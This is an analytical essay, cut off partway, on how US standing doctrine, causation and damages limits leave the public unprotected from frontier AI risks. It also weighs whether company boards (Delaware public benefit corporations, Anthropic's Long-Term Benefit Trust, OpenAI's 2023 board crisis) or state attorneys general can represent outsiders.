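# How governments can represent the public in frontier AI development where private lawsuits cannot

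## Whose interests private law leaves unprotected

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "frontier AI" for systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced systems in existence. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written to advise the state's governor, expects large benefits in medicine, agriculture and education. It also warns that without safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, but notes that experts disagree on how probable such harm is.

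Most of the people whom frontier AI could harm have no dealings with the companies that develop it. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Those who could represent these people include company directors with duties to the public, US state attorneys general, government shareholders and a separate public advocate. Some writers think that no government representative is necessary. Whether one is needed depends largely on how well people can already protect themselves.

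### Contract, vote and lawsuit

People who deal with a company can bargain for protection in a contract, such as a warranty or a promise about their data. Shareholders can vote to elect directors or oppose a merger. People the company injures can sue for a private remedy, either damages (money for harm done) or an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop).

A contract protects the people who make it, but users of a chatbot accept terms that the developer wrote and that they cannot change. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a study of AI tools that give legal help, notes that providers frequently use such terms to limit what they will owe. People outside the contract are in a worse position. A family whose town loses its water supply to hackers using an AI model has no agreement with the developer and never had an occasion to ask for one, and the developer's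 customers have little reason to pay extra for a safeguard that protects strangers. The same is true of people abroad who never use the model, and people not yet born cannot agree to anything. A translator whose job is replaced by AI has a contract with an employer, but is not a party to the deal between the employer and the developer that ends the job.

Shareholders generally vote in proportion to the capital they hold, so somebody with $1 million in ordinary shares has a thousand times as many votes as somebody with $1,000, whatever either of them stands to lose in an accident. Many technology founders hold shares with extra votes, and an unlisted company can largely choose its investors. An outsider who bought a share would vote alongside people with a different interest, because limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the price of the share while the gain from a successful model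 has no cap. Foreigners and displaced workers can buy shares in a listed company on the same terms as anyone else, but this helps them very little. Future generations have no votes because they do not yet own anything.

Of these protections, only the lawsuit is open in principle to a complete stranger. People not yet born might sue one day, if the company still exists and the deadline for suing has not passed, but they cannot ask a court to reduce the risk now. Foreigners can sue in the United States, but a judge may dismiss the case if another country's courts are more convenient. They can also sue at home, but they would struggle to collect from a company with no assets there.

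Workers displaced by AI usually have no claim against its developer. Their lost wages are a real injury and can be large, but the common law does not treat loss from lawful competition as a wrong. For the same reason, a typesetter had no claim against the makers of word processors. A displaced worker can sometimes sue the employer, for example over unpaid severance.

### Risk without injury

Federal courts in the United States hear a claim only if the claimant has standing, meaning that they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. The rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits those courts to "cases" and "controversies". Someone who fears a future AI accident has not yet suffered such an injury.

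The US Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned a statute that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, media organisations and human rights groups who talked to likely targets asked the courts to strike it down. An appeals court let them proceed, because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would pick up their conversations. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and this one depended on a string of guesses:

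- the government would target the claimants' contacts;
- it would use this statute and not some other power;
- the surveillance court would approve;
- the interception would succeed;
- the claimants' own words would be in the catch.

The claimants had also spent money to keep their conversations private, but the Court held that people cannot manufacture standing by spending money on a hypothetical danger. The majority also rejected the objection that nobody would then be able to challenge the statute. It thought this was untrue, and said it would not be a reason to find standing even if it were true.

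Fear of an AI catastrophe has much the same structure. Suppose a resident of Ohio wants an injunction against the release of a model that might help somebody make a pathogen. The resident has to argue that the developer will release the model, that a malicious person will try to use it, that the safeguards will fail, that the attack will work and that it will reach Ohio. Several of these steps depend on the choices of strangers, and the US Supreme Court in *Clapper* was reluctant to guess how independent decision-makers would act. Still, in *Hunt v. OpenAI Inc*, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, acting without counsel, asked a court to prevent "imminent and potentially irreversible harm" to the state's residents from OpenAI's systems.

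Eight years after *Clapper*, the US Supreme Court decided *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a case about credit files. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had files on 8,185 people that misleadingly flagged them as potential terrorists or serious criminals. During the period at issue, it sent the files of 1,853 of them to possible lenders. A jury awarded each of the 8,185 more than $7,000. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 could claim damages because they had suffered a harm close to defamation, but that the other 6,332 could not. It compared the second group to someone whose neighbour writes an insulting letter about them and then leaves it in a drawer.

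The 6,332 class members argued that they had at least been put at risk. The US Supreme Court compared them to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She was in danger, but she has no damages to collect. The Court left open whether distress at knowing of a danger could count as an injury. It also confirmed that a person at risk may seek an injunction if the harm is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". In practice, damages become available after the harm and an injunction only shortly before it. Neither is much use for an accident that would be very large and hard to reverse, and whose date nobody can predict.

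Congress cannot simply legislate around this by creating a private right of action, which is a statute's permission for private persons to sue over its violation. The US Supreme Court considered an imaginary law letting every American collect $100 from any business that broke any pollution rule, and concluded that people without harm of their own could not use it in federal court. A federal law that let every resident sue over a developer's breach of a safety rule would have the same defect. This is not a complete bar, because state courts set their own rules on standing. The majority also wrote that private plaintiffs are "not charged with pursuing the public interest" and that the executive branch is responsible for deciding which violations to pursue. On this view, the government can act for outsiders if it chooses to.

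A frontier developer has already benefited from the ruling. According to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge dismissed a claim by news organisations that OpenAI had stripped copyright information from their articles. They could not get damages because they had shown no "actual adverse effects", or an injunction because they had shown no "substantial risk" of the future harm they feared. A member of the public with a general worry about AI has less to support a claim than these organisations, which had lawyers, a statute and identifiable articles of their own.

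*Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, contends that lower courts and commentators read both cases too broadly. It argues that *Clapper* matters only where it is unclear whether the challenged policy touches the claimants at all. It also notes that the probability of an injury depends on how the injury is described. A future accident may be unlikely, but if wrongful exposure to danger is itself an injury, that injury is certain and has already happened. The article would let the underlying law decide, within limits, which description counts. That would leave legislators some room to make exposure to AI risk actionable. Beske, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, is more pessimistic about current law, arguing that since *TransUnion* Congress has lost the power to discourage exposure to risk by putting a price on it. The disagreement is unresolved,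 and a person at risk today would have to win it in court before the rest of their case could be heard.

### Small losses and uncertain causes

Standing is easier to establish once harm has occurred. Justia's *Substantial Interest*, a commentary on the constitutional rules, explains that a concrete harm can support a suit even when a great many people share it. The difficulty is the cost of suing. If an AI-driven fraud takes $3 billion from 100 million people (invented figures), each has lost $30 and none will hire a lawyer. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* makes the related point that people who turn to AI for legal help because they cannot afford a lawyer would need one to sue over bad advice.

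The usual remedy is a class action, which lets one claimant sue for everybody in the same position, but under *TransUnion* every member must have standing to recover damages. The 6,332 class members lost partly because their lawyers had not shown which files had been sent out, and that kind of proof is expensive with 100 million victims. Organising outside the courts is also hard. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) lists lack of money and technical expertise among the barriers for public interest groups, and adds that a system's design can hide that many people share a problem.

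Proving causation is a separate and sometimes greater obstacle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region faces a 2 percent chance each year of a damaging attack on its power grid, and that a new AI model raises this to 3 percent. If an attack happens, there is about a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the model. A US civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone the victims of every such attack would lose, even though the developer increased the danger by half.

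Better evidence can make a particular case succeed. Records of the attackers' conversations with the model might show that they relied on it at every step. But the developer may be the only one who holds those records, and Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry was systematically opaque in key areas, including safety practices, testing before release and effects after it. The victims would also have to answer the argument that the attackers, not the developer, are to blame.

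### Damages larger than the company

Even if the victims clear all of these hurdles, the company may be unable to pay. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. The economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company will take too little care to prevent accidents, because it will disregard any liability beyond its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) cites empirical studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence for this effect.

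For frontier AI the arithmetic looks like this, with illustrative numbers throughout. A project carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion.

The company behind the project is worth $900 billion. Even if every victim sued and won, they could not collect more than that, so the company's expected liability is at most

$900 billion × 1/1,000 = $0.9 billion.

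Outsiders bear the remaining $9.1 billion. A safeguard that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, but it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $0.45 billion. A company that considered only its legal exposure would reject it.

The $0.9 billion is probably an overestimate, because an accident on this scale would destroy much of the company's value before any court ruled, and some victims would be unable to prove that the company caused their harm. The calculation measures only the incentive that liability adds. Companies also have other reasons to be careful, including their reputation and their executives' own safety.

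Expected liability falls short of expected loss only when the harm exceeds the company's worth. If the same company ran a 1 in 1,000 chance of $500 billion in harm, both would be $0.5 billion. A rich developer can therefore pay for most accidents, and this objection to private lawsuits is about catastrophes. A start-up with $50 million would be unable to pay for much smaller harms.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, makes one of several proposals to strengthen liability, recommending compulsory insurance modeled on that for nuclear power. But *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof (unable to pay damages) for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. A representative who can only collect money afterwards therefore cannot protect the public from such risks.

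### Who has no remedy, and who has one

These obstacles affect some people more than others. The table is a rough classification under US law, and a good lawyer could probably argue for classifying some of the entries differently.

| Who | What they can do against the developer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People not yet born | Nothing today | None |
| People exposed to a catastrophic risk that has not materialised | Seek an injunction, if they can show that harm is imminent and substantial; no damages for the risk alone | None in most cases |
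| Workers who lose their jobs to lawful automation | Usually nothing, because nobody has broken a duty to them | None in most cases |
| People abroad whom a model has harmed | Sue in the US or at home, with trouble over the place of trial or over collection | Weak |
| Many people with small losses | Join a class action, if each can show an injury | Weak |
| Victims of a criminal who used a model | Sue, if they can prove that the model made the difference | Weak |
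| Paying customers | Sue under a contract that the developer wrote | Weak to fair |
| A company whose systems a developer's AI breaks into | Sue for its own losses | Good |

The last row shows what private law does well. A company that suffers a break-in has already lost money, has logs that may identify the intruder, and can afford lawyers. Its losses will normally be well within what a large developer can pay, though the two sides may still dispute whether the developer was careless. But because the company sues for itself, it can accept a private settlement and agree not to disclose how the break-in happened, even if the same fault endangers everybody else.

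### What a representative could do

A public representative is a person or body with legal power to act for people who cannot effectively act for themselves. That power can take four forms, which suit different groups in the table.

A government can sue on behalf of its population, as US states can under the doctrine of *parens patriae*. This helps most where many people have small losses, since one public lawsuit replaces millions of private ones. It does not by itself solve the problems of proving causation or of a defendant who cannot pay.

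A representative can also have a right to see the evidence and be heard before a regulator approves a model or writes a rule. This right does not depend on anyone having been injured, so it can serve people who are only at risk, including future people. It works only if a regulator has such decisions to make.

A representative inside the company can vote as a director or shareholder. A director can also see plans and object to them before the company acts on them, but may lose the vote.

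Finally, a representative can enforce the company's charter if it commits the company to a public purpose. Private claimants find this difficult even when they are rich. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its founding mission, but in May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion claim because he had brought it too late, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

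All four forms require somebody to decide what the public's interest is, and there is no agreed answer. Cohen and Suzor call it an open-textured standard and say that nearly everyone accepts that it goes beyond private interests but agrees on little else. Governments and AI companies both claim to serve it. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and they acknowledge that others may contest this and the other assumptions behind their proposals.

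Members of the public disagree about AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians on generative AI in which 31 percent described themselves as worried and 17 percent as pessimistic, against 27 percent optimistic and 11 percent excited. A representative could not please them all, and a majority can overlook a harm that falls on a minority. Outsiders' interests also conflict. A patient waiting for a new drug may want AI development to go faster, while a worker in an exposed trade wants it to slow down, and people not yet born have a stake in both getting the drug and avoiding a catastrophe. Cohen and Suzor conclude that the public must be able to use courts, ombudsmen or organised groups to challenge whoever claims to decide on its behalf. That applies to a government's representative as much as to a company's board.

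## The view that company boards can represent the public

A company's directors appoint its chief executive, approve its largest decisions and can ask to see what it is building. Under stakeholder governance, they use these powers to weigh the interests of workers, customers and the public as well as those of shareholders. The idea spread in the United States in the late twentieth century, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, endorsed it in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic took it further than most companies. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, their founders doubted that the profit motive would keep AI safe, so they gave their boards unusual freedom from investors.

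### What a board can do that a court cannot

A director who thinks a model is dangerous can vote to delay it without having been injured or proving causation. The vote happens while the harm can still be avoided, so it matters much less that the company could not pay for the damage afterwards. A board that counted strangers' losses in full would buy the $2 billion safeguard from the earlier illustration, which was not worth buying if the company considered only its liability.

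Directors can also consider people who have no legal claim. If a product would put translators out of work, a board could introduce it gradually or pay for retraining. The board could also consider the interests of foreigners and people not yet born without waiting for a legislature to define their rights.

Supporters of this view doubt that governments can represent the public alone. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, point out that regulators know less about AI than the companies do, that the industry may capture them, and that research can move to another country. Governments may also want AI for military purposes, which gives them a reason to overlook its dangers.

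*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises a more general argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. No government can write rules that make companies bear the cost of every externality, and some harms are much cheaper to prevent than to repair. A power company, for example, would spend less on burning less coal than on removing the pollution from the air afterwards. If repair were always as cheap as prevention, companies could maximise profit and leave their shareholders to spend the dividends on good causes. Because it often is not, Hart and Zingales think companies should pursue what their shareholders want overall, including what they want as citizens, even if that lowers the share price somewhat. An AI model that anyone can download is a fairly clear case, because the developer can decide not to publish it, but shareholders cannot undo the release by donating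 money afterwards.

Under this argument, directors should protect outsiders only as far as shareholders care about them. They would ignore a villager abroad if the shareholders did. Stakeholder governance requires directors to consider outsiders even when shareholders don't, but most company law gives them little reason to do so.

### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the law expects directors of an ordinary company to put shareholders' returns ahead of safety when the two conflict, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain. In practice, courts give directors a lot of discretion, but less when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought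 the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a different duty. Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law tells them to balance three things:

- the financial interests of the stockholders;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
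- the specific public benefit that the company has written into its charter.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business arm is also a public benefit corporation. More than 40 states have adopted some version of this legal form since the early 2010s, but fewer than two dozen such companies have listed shares, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. Until Anthropic, the listed companies were all far smaller, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker.

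Delaware law permits directors to protect outsiders but hardly ever compels them to. The statute does not specify how much weight each of the three interests should get, and courts rarely second-guess how directors balance them. Under section 365, a decision about the balance is lawful if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that reads a worrying report from its safety team and discusses it properly has therefore probably complied, whether it then releases the model or waits a year.

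Section 367 restricts who can bring a case about the balance. The claimants must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is the smaller amount. For an unlisted company worth $900 billion the threshold is

$900 billion × 2% = $18 billion,

which is more than almost anyone except a founder or a very large investor could hold. For a listed company of the same value it is $2 million, or about 0.0002 percent of the shares.

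Anthropic moved from the 2 percent rule to the $2 million rule when it listed in November 2026. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, so before the listing a claimant would have needed $19.3 billion of stock. Afterward, $2 million was enough, which is about 26,000 shares at $78, the top of the price range reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI had postponed its own listing, so the 2 percent rule still applied to it.

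A safety charity with a rich donor could therefore buy enough shares to sue Anthropic, though it would still have to overcome the deference that judges give directors. But an investor who thinks the company spends too much on safety could sue under the same threshold, and there are probably more investors like that than safety charities with $2 million to spend on shares. People whom the company harms cannot sue over the balance directors strike unless they own enough shares. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty merely because the company's conduct affects them.

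Outsiders may not even learn how the directors balanced the competing interests. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders only every other year, and HeadTopics notes that the company need not publish the report. The academic literature that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews is sceptical of the form. Some scholars consider it nearly redundant, because courts already protect the directors of ordinary companies who choose to consider stakeholders. That seems a little too harsh, given what Gadinis says about takeovers. A board that wants to refuse a rich but reckless buyer is safer in a public benefit corporation, though the form does little to stop a board that wants to accept.

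### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or align their incentives with the public's. The company therefore created the trust, a separate body, to choose many of Anthropic's directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial stake in Anthropic.

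Anthropic's board appointed the first trustees. The sitting trustees have since chosen new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic said when Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, joined. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, was chair when the company filed for its listing in October 2026. No government, court or public body has a say in these appointments.

The Trust's power comes from one special share. Anthropic's prospectus divides the rest of the votes among four other classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Anthropic describe as follows.

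| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | The Class T directors only |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9 percent, at one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
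| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can decide a general shareholder vote. Public investors cannot outvote those four founders, even if all the investors vote the same way.

Many accounts, including *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), say the Trust chooses four of the seven directors. Ortutay describes a weaker position, in which the Trust elects three directors by itself and the other shareholders, in effect the founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

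Because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Suppose the trustees want to stop the release of a model that they consider dangerous. They cannot forbid the release or dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can try to persuade the directors, and they can replace the three they elect on their own. If the founders' three directors want to go ahead, the trustees also need the seventh director's vote, and they cannot remove that director without the committee. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

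The seat had also mattered before the listing. On 7 October 2026 the pseudonymous loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors from the Trust, three from other shareholders and one empty Trust seat. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but while one was empty, Amodei would have decided any vote in which the two groups opposed each other.

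The founders can also abolish the Trust if all seven of them and a majority of the voting shareholders consent, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. The unanimity requirement is a real safeguard, because any one founder can block abolition. But it depends on seven colleagues who have worked together for years, and it gives nobody outside the company a vote.

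The Class F share will disappear once most of the founders have left, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. The trustees may eventually have much more power than they do now, but the company could easily make its most dangerous decisions before then.

The trustees answer to very few people. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who neglects the job. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this kind of trust exists to achieve a purpose and not to benefit particular people. Anthropic's lawyers said in 2023 that the company could sue to enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this a curious choice. Shareholders might sue trustees who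 cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who let the company make money dangerously. The trust agreement is also secret, so the public cannot check what the trustees have promised to do. By contrast, a state attorney general can normally sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was a gamble on the character of five people. Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension investments as its comptroller, accepts that a public benefit corporation could help balance safety against growth. But he objects in HeadTopics that Anthropic's version gives the public no way to hold the seven founders to account.

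### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales want companies to consider more than profit, but they predict that companies will gradually stop doing so, a process they call amoral drift. It starts with the shareholders of a listed company, who may be decent people.

Imagine a woman with $10,000 of shares in a clean company. A bidder offers $11,000 for them and plans to make the company more profitable by polluting. If the decision were hers alone, she would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution. But there are thousands of other shareholders, and the chance that her shares decide the outcome is perhaps 1 in 10,000. She feels responsible only to that extent, so the pollution weighs

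$5,000 × 1/10,000 = $0.50

in her decision, against a gain of $1,000. She sells, and so do the others. (The figures are invented.) Directors who want to keep their jobs see this coming and pollute first, so that no bidder can offer more. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price, and they behave the same way when there is no bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants to prevent this could write the social purpose into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes or give control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. All three remedies take power from ordinary shareholders. Anthropic has used each of them in some form, and its founders' 50.1 percent makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible.

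*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Their employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", own large financial stakes and, unlike index fund investors, can cripple the company by leaving. Most theories of stakeholder governance hold that employees need protection from the pursuit of profit, but at these companies they share in that pursuit.

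Owning shares changes how much risk an employee wants. Suppose that releasing a model early has a 60 percent chance of doubling the company's value and a 40 percent chance of bankrupting it. An employee who receives only a salary has a 40 percent chance of losing the job and nothing to gain. A colleague with $10 million of shares can expect them to be worth

0.6 × $20 million + 0.4 × $0 = $12 million.

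The colleague will favour the release, especially if another developer would hire them the next day. Neither calculation includes the harm the model might do to people outside the company.

NPR puts the combined stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, though it is no doubt distributed very unevenly. The suppliers Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom took part in a $26 billion share sale alongside the listing, according to Observer. Anthropic has committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Class N shares carry almost no votes, but Anthropic needs so much computing power that it has to listen to the firms that provide it.

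One objection to the theory is that people who join a company with a safety mission may care more about safety than the average shareholder does, and that employees have better information than any outsider. Both points are plausible, and an employee who resigns over a danger can do more to stop it than an investor who sells. But the theory applies even if employees are not greedy, as long as a delay costs them a lot of money and mostly benefits strangers.

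*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers several ways to change the financial incentives of employees and investors. A company could grant staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, whoever measured it would have great influence over employees' pay, and some dangers would appear only after the three years. A company could also raise money by selling bonds it must repay only if it fails its social goals, or by taking on low-interest debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission. It could then pay staff and suppliers in cash. The chapter expresses doubt that enough investors would accept such terms, and it is hard to see who would do so at Anthropic's present scale.

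### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more formal independence from investors than almost any other in the industry. A nonprofit with no shareholders controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to its mission. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Large numbers of employees threatened to resign. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and provided much of the company's computing power, promised them all jobs and played a central role in the negotiations over Altman's return. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The employees also had money at stake. Investors were withdrawing from a deal to buy their shares and were considering valuing the shares at zero. A similar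 sale a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The order of events fits *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* well. Ordinary shareholders had no vote and played little part, while employees and a supplier defeated a board that had the legal right to act. This is strong evidence that a board's legal control gives it little power if the staff can leave together and a rival will hire them.

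The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is weaker evidence about safety. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI itself announced that finding, after new directors had taken over, and the details remain in dispute. One former director said afterwards that the purpose had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Trust and safety are also hard to separate completely, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is safe. Still, the board dismissed a popular leader and hardly explained why. It did not ask employees to give up money to prevent a particular danger. Some employees may have acted out of loyalty or confusion more than financial interest, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its own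 account as partly speculative.

A board that published a frightening test result and asked for a three-month delay might have kept much of its staff. Nobody knows, because no frontier developer's board has publicly tried this against united opposition from its employees. OpenAI has since changed its structure under a 2025 agreement with state attorneys general.

Anthropic's employees would have similar leverage in a crisis, and more money at stake. Its founders are in a stronger position than Altman was, because they elect three directors and can help dissolve the Trust. The structure is therefore best at protecting cautious managers from everyone else. If the founders agreed with the trustees about a danger, the company could probably withstand pressure from investors for a long time. But if they disagreed, the trustees would face opposition from the founders as well as the staff.

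### Whether any board can handle a catastrophe

Tallarita's objection would apply even to a well-designed board. Writing in the *Harvard Business Review* soon after Altman's return, he argued that good company governance could help during a transitional period but could not replace government control of catastrophic risks in the long term. Board Agenda reported in December 2023 that he thought it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug" once an AI system became uncontrollable. Before then, he argued, directors would face constant pressure from the profit motive, and nobody had yet designed a company immune to amoral drift.

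He also doubted that independence from investors was enough. Directors need an incentive to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. They also need what he calls cognitive distance, which means seeing the risks differently from the people who build the technology. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman may have had too little cognitive distance because it included so many AI experts. Its replacement, which has more conventional business people, might also have too little.

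The point about timing is less damaging than it looks. A regulator would also be too late once a system was out of control, and directors can see a dangerous project months before a regulator hears of it. Competition is a more serious problem. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

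If the board of one company eliminates its own risk entirely, the figure falls only to

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

The improvement will be smaller still if the cautious company's customers and engineers move to the other four. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect something like this. They think conventional companies will find it easier to raise money and hire, and that the unconventional ones will have to imitate them to keep up.

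On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure. That promise is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and thinks a slowdown is useful only if the whole industry joins. Both could be true if Amodei's promise applies to particular models and the prospectus applies to the general pace of development. The prospectus also warns investors that the mission may lead the company to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later, but it does not require the board to delay anything.

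Another reply is that boards of this kind have worked elsewhere. Foundations control many companies in Denmark, and their directors answer to no ordinary shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein summarise the research as mixed but fairly positive, with such companies generally performing about as well financially as others, often with somewhat less risk. The evidence on their social record is thinner, but suggests they do at least as well. This counts against the idea that a board without shareholders must become lazy or ineffective. The evidence is less reassuring about rare disasters, because a brewery or a shipping company can have an excellent record for a century without facing a decision that could kill millions of people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also cites research finding that these companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, and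 doubts that Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, will come to feel that way.

Tallarita himself leaves some room for private solutions. He thinks their best hope is for safety to be profitable, for example because customers will pay for it. That could work for faults that customers notice, but it is unlikely to protect strangers from a danger that falls mainly on them, for the same reason that contracts do not.

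McDonnell and Rozenshtein would use government to strengthen the boards. Regulators could scrutinise the safety tests of companies with better structures less often, or prefer those companies for public contracts. At the extreme, they could allow only companies with an approved structure to develop AI, which would remove competition from less careful rivals, at least within one country. The government could also appoint one or two directors. But regulators would first have to know which structures work, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein think it is too early to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They warn that the greatest risk may be that governments are so impressed by a company's board that they supervise the company too little.

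## The view that attorneys general should act for the public

An attorney general is the chief law officer of a US state. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and Delaware, where both incorporated. A developer's founders and staff cannot dismiss an attorney general the way they can force out a director. Attorneys general can sue on behalf of the state's population, enforce statutes that private people cannot, and supervise charities.

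### Suing for a whole population

*Parens patriae* is Latin for "parent of the country". In England it referred to the Crown's responsibility for children and for adults who could not manage their own affairs. American courts developed a different version, which lets a state sue someone who harms its population at large.

The US Supreme Court's *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907) concerned two companies that smelted copper in Tennessee, near the Georgia border. Their sulphurous fumes drifted across five Georgia counties and, according to the state, were destroying forests, orchards and crops. Georgia asked Tennessee to intervene, without success. Georgia had first sued in 1904 but dropped the case when the companies stopped roasting ore in open heaps. The companies then built tall chimneys, which Georgia believed carried the gas further.

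Georgia owned very little of the affected land, so its losses were small. Justice Holmes wrote that this hardly mattered, because a state has an interest in its earth and air "independent of and behind the titles of its citizens". He gave less weight to the cost of closing the smelters than he would have in a lawsuit between neighbours, and he counted the damage the fumes threatened as well as the damage already done. He let Georgia judge whether the lawsuit would do its citizens more harm than good. Justice Harlan agreed that Georgia should win, but thought a state should have to prove everything a private claimant would.

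Georgia then waited eight years for a final order against one of the companies, which could not agree with the state on how to run its furnaces. In its second *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* decision (1915), the US Supreme Court allowed that company to operate only on terms the Court set. According to *This Day in History*, an environmental history site, a professor from Vanderbilt University inspected the works under the Court's orders.

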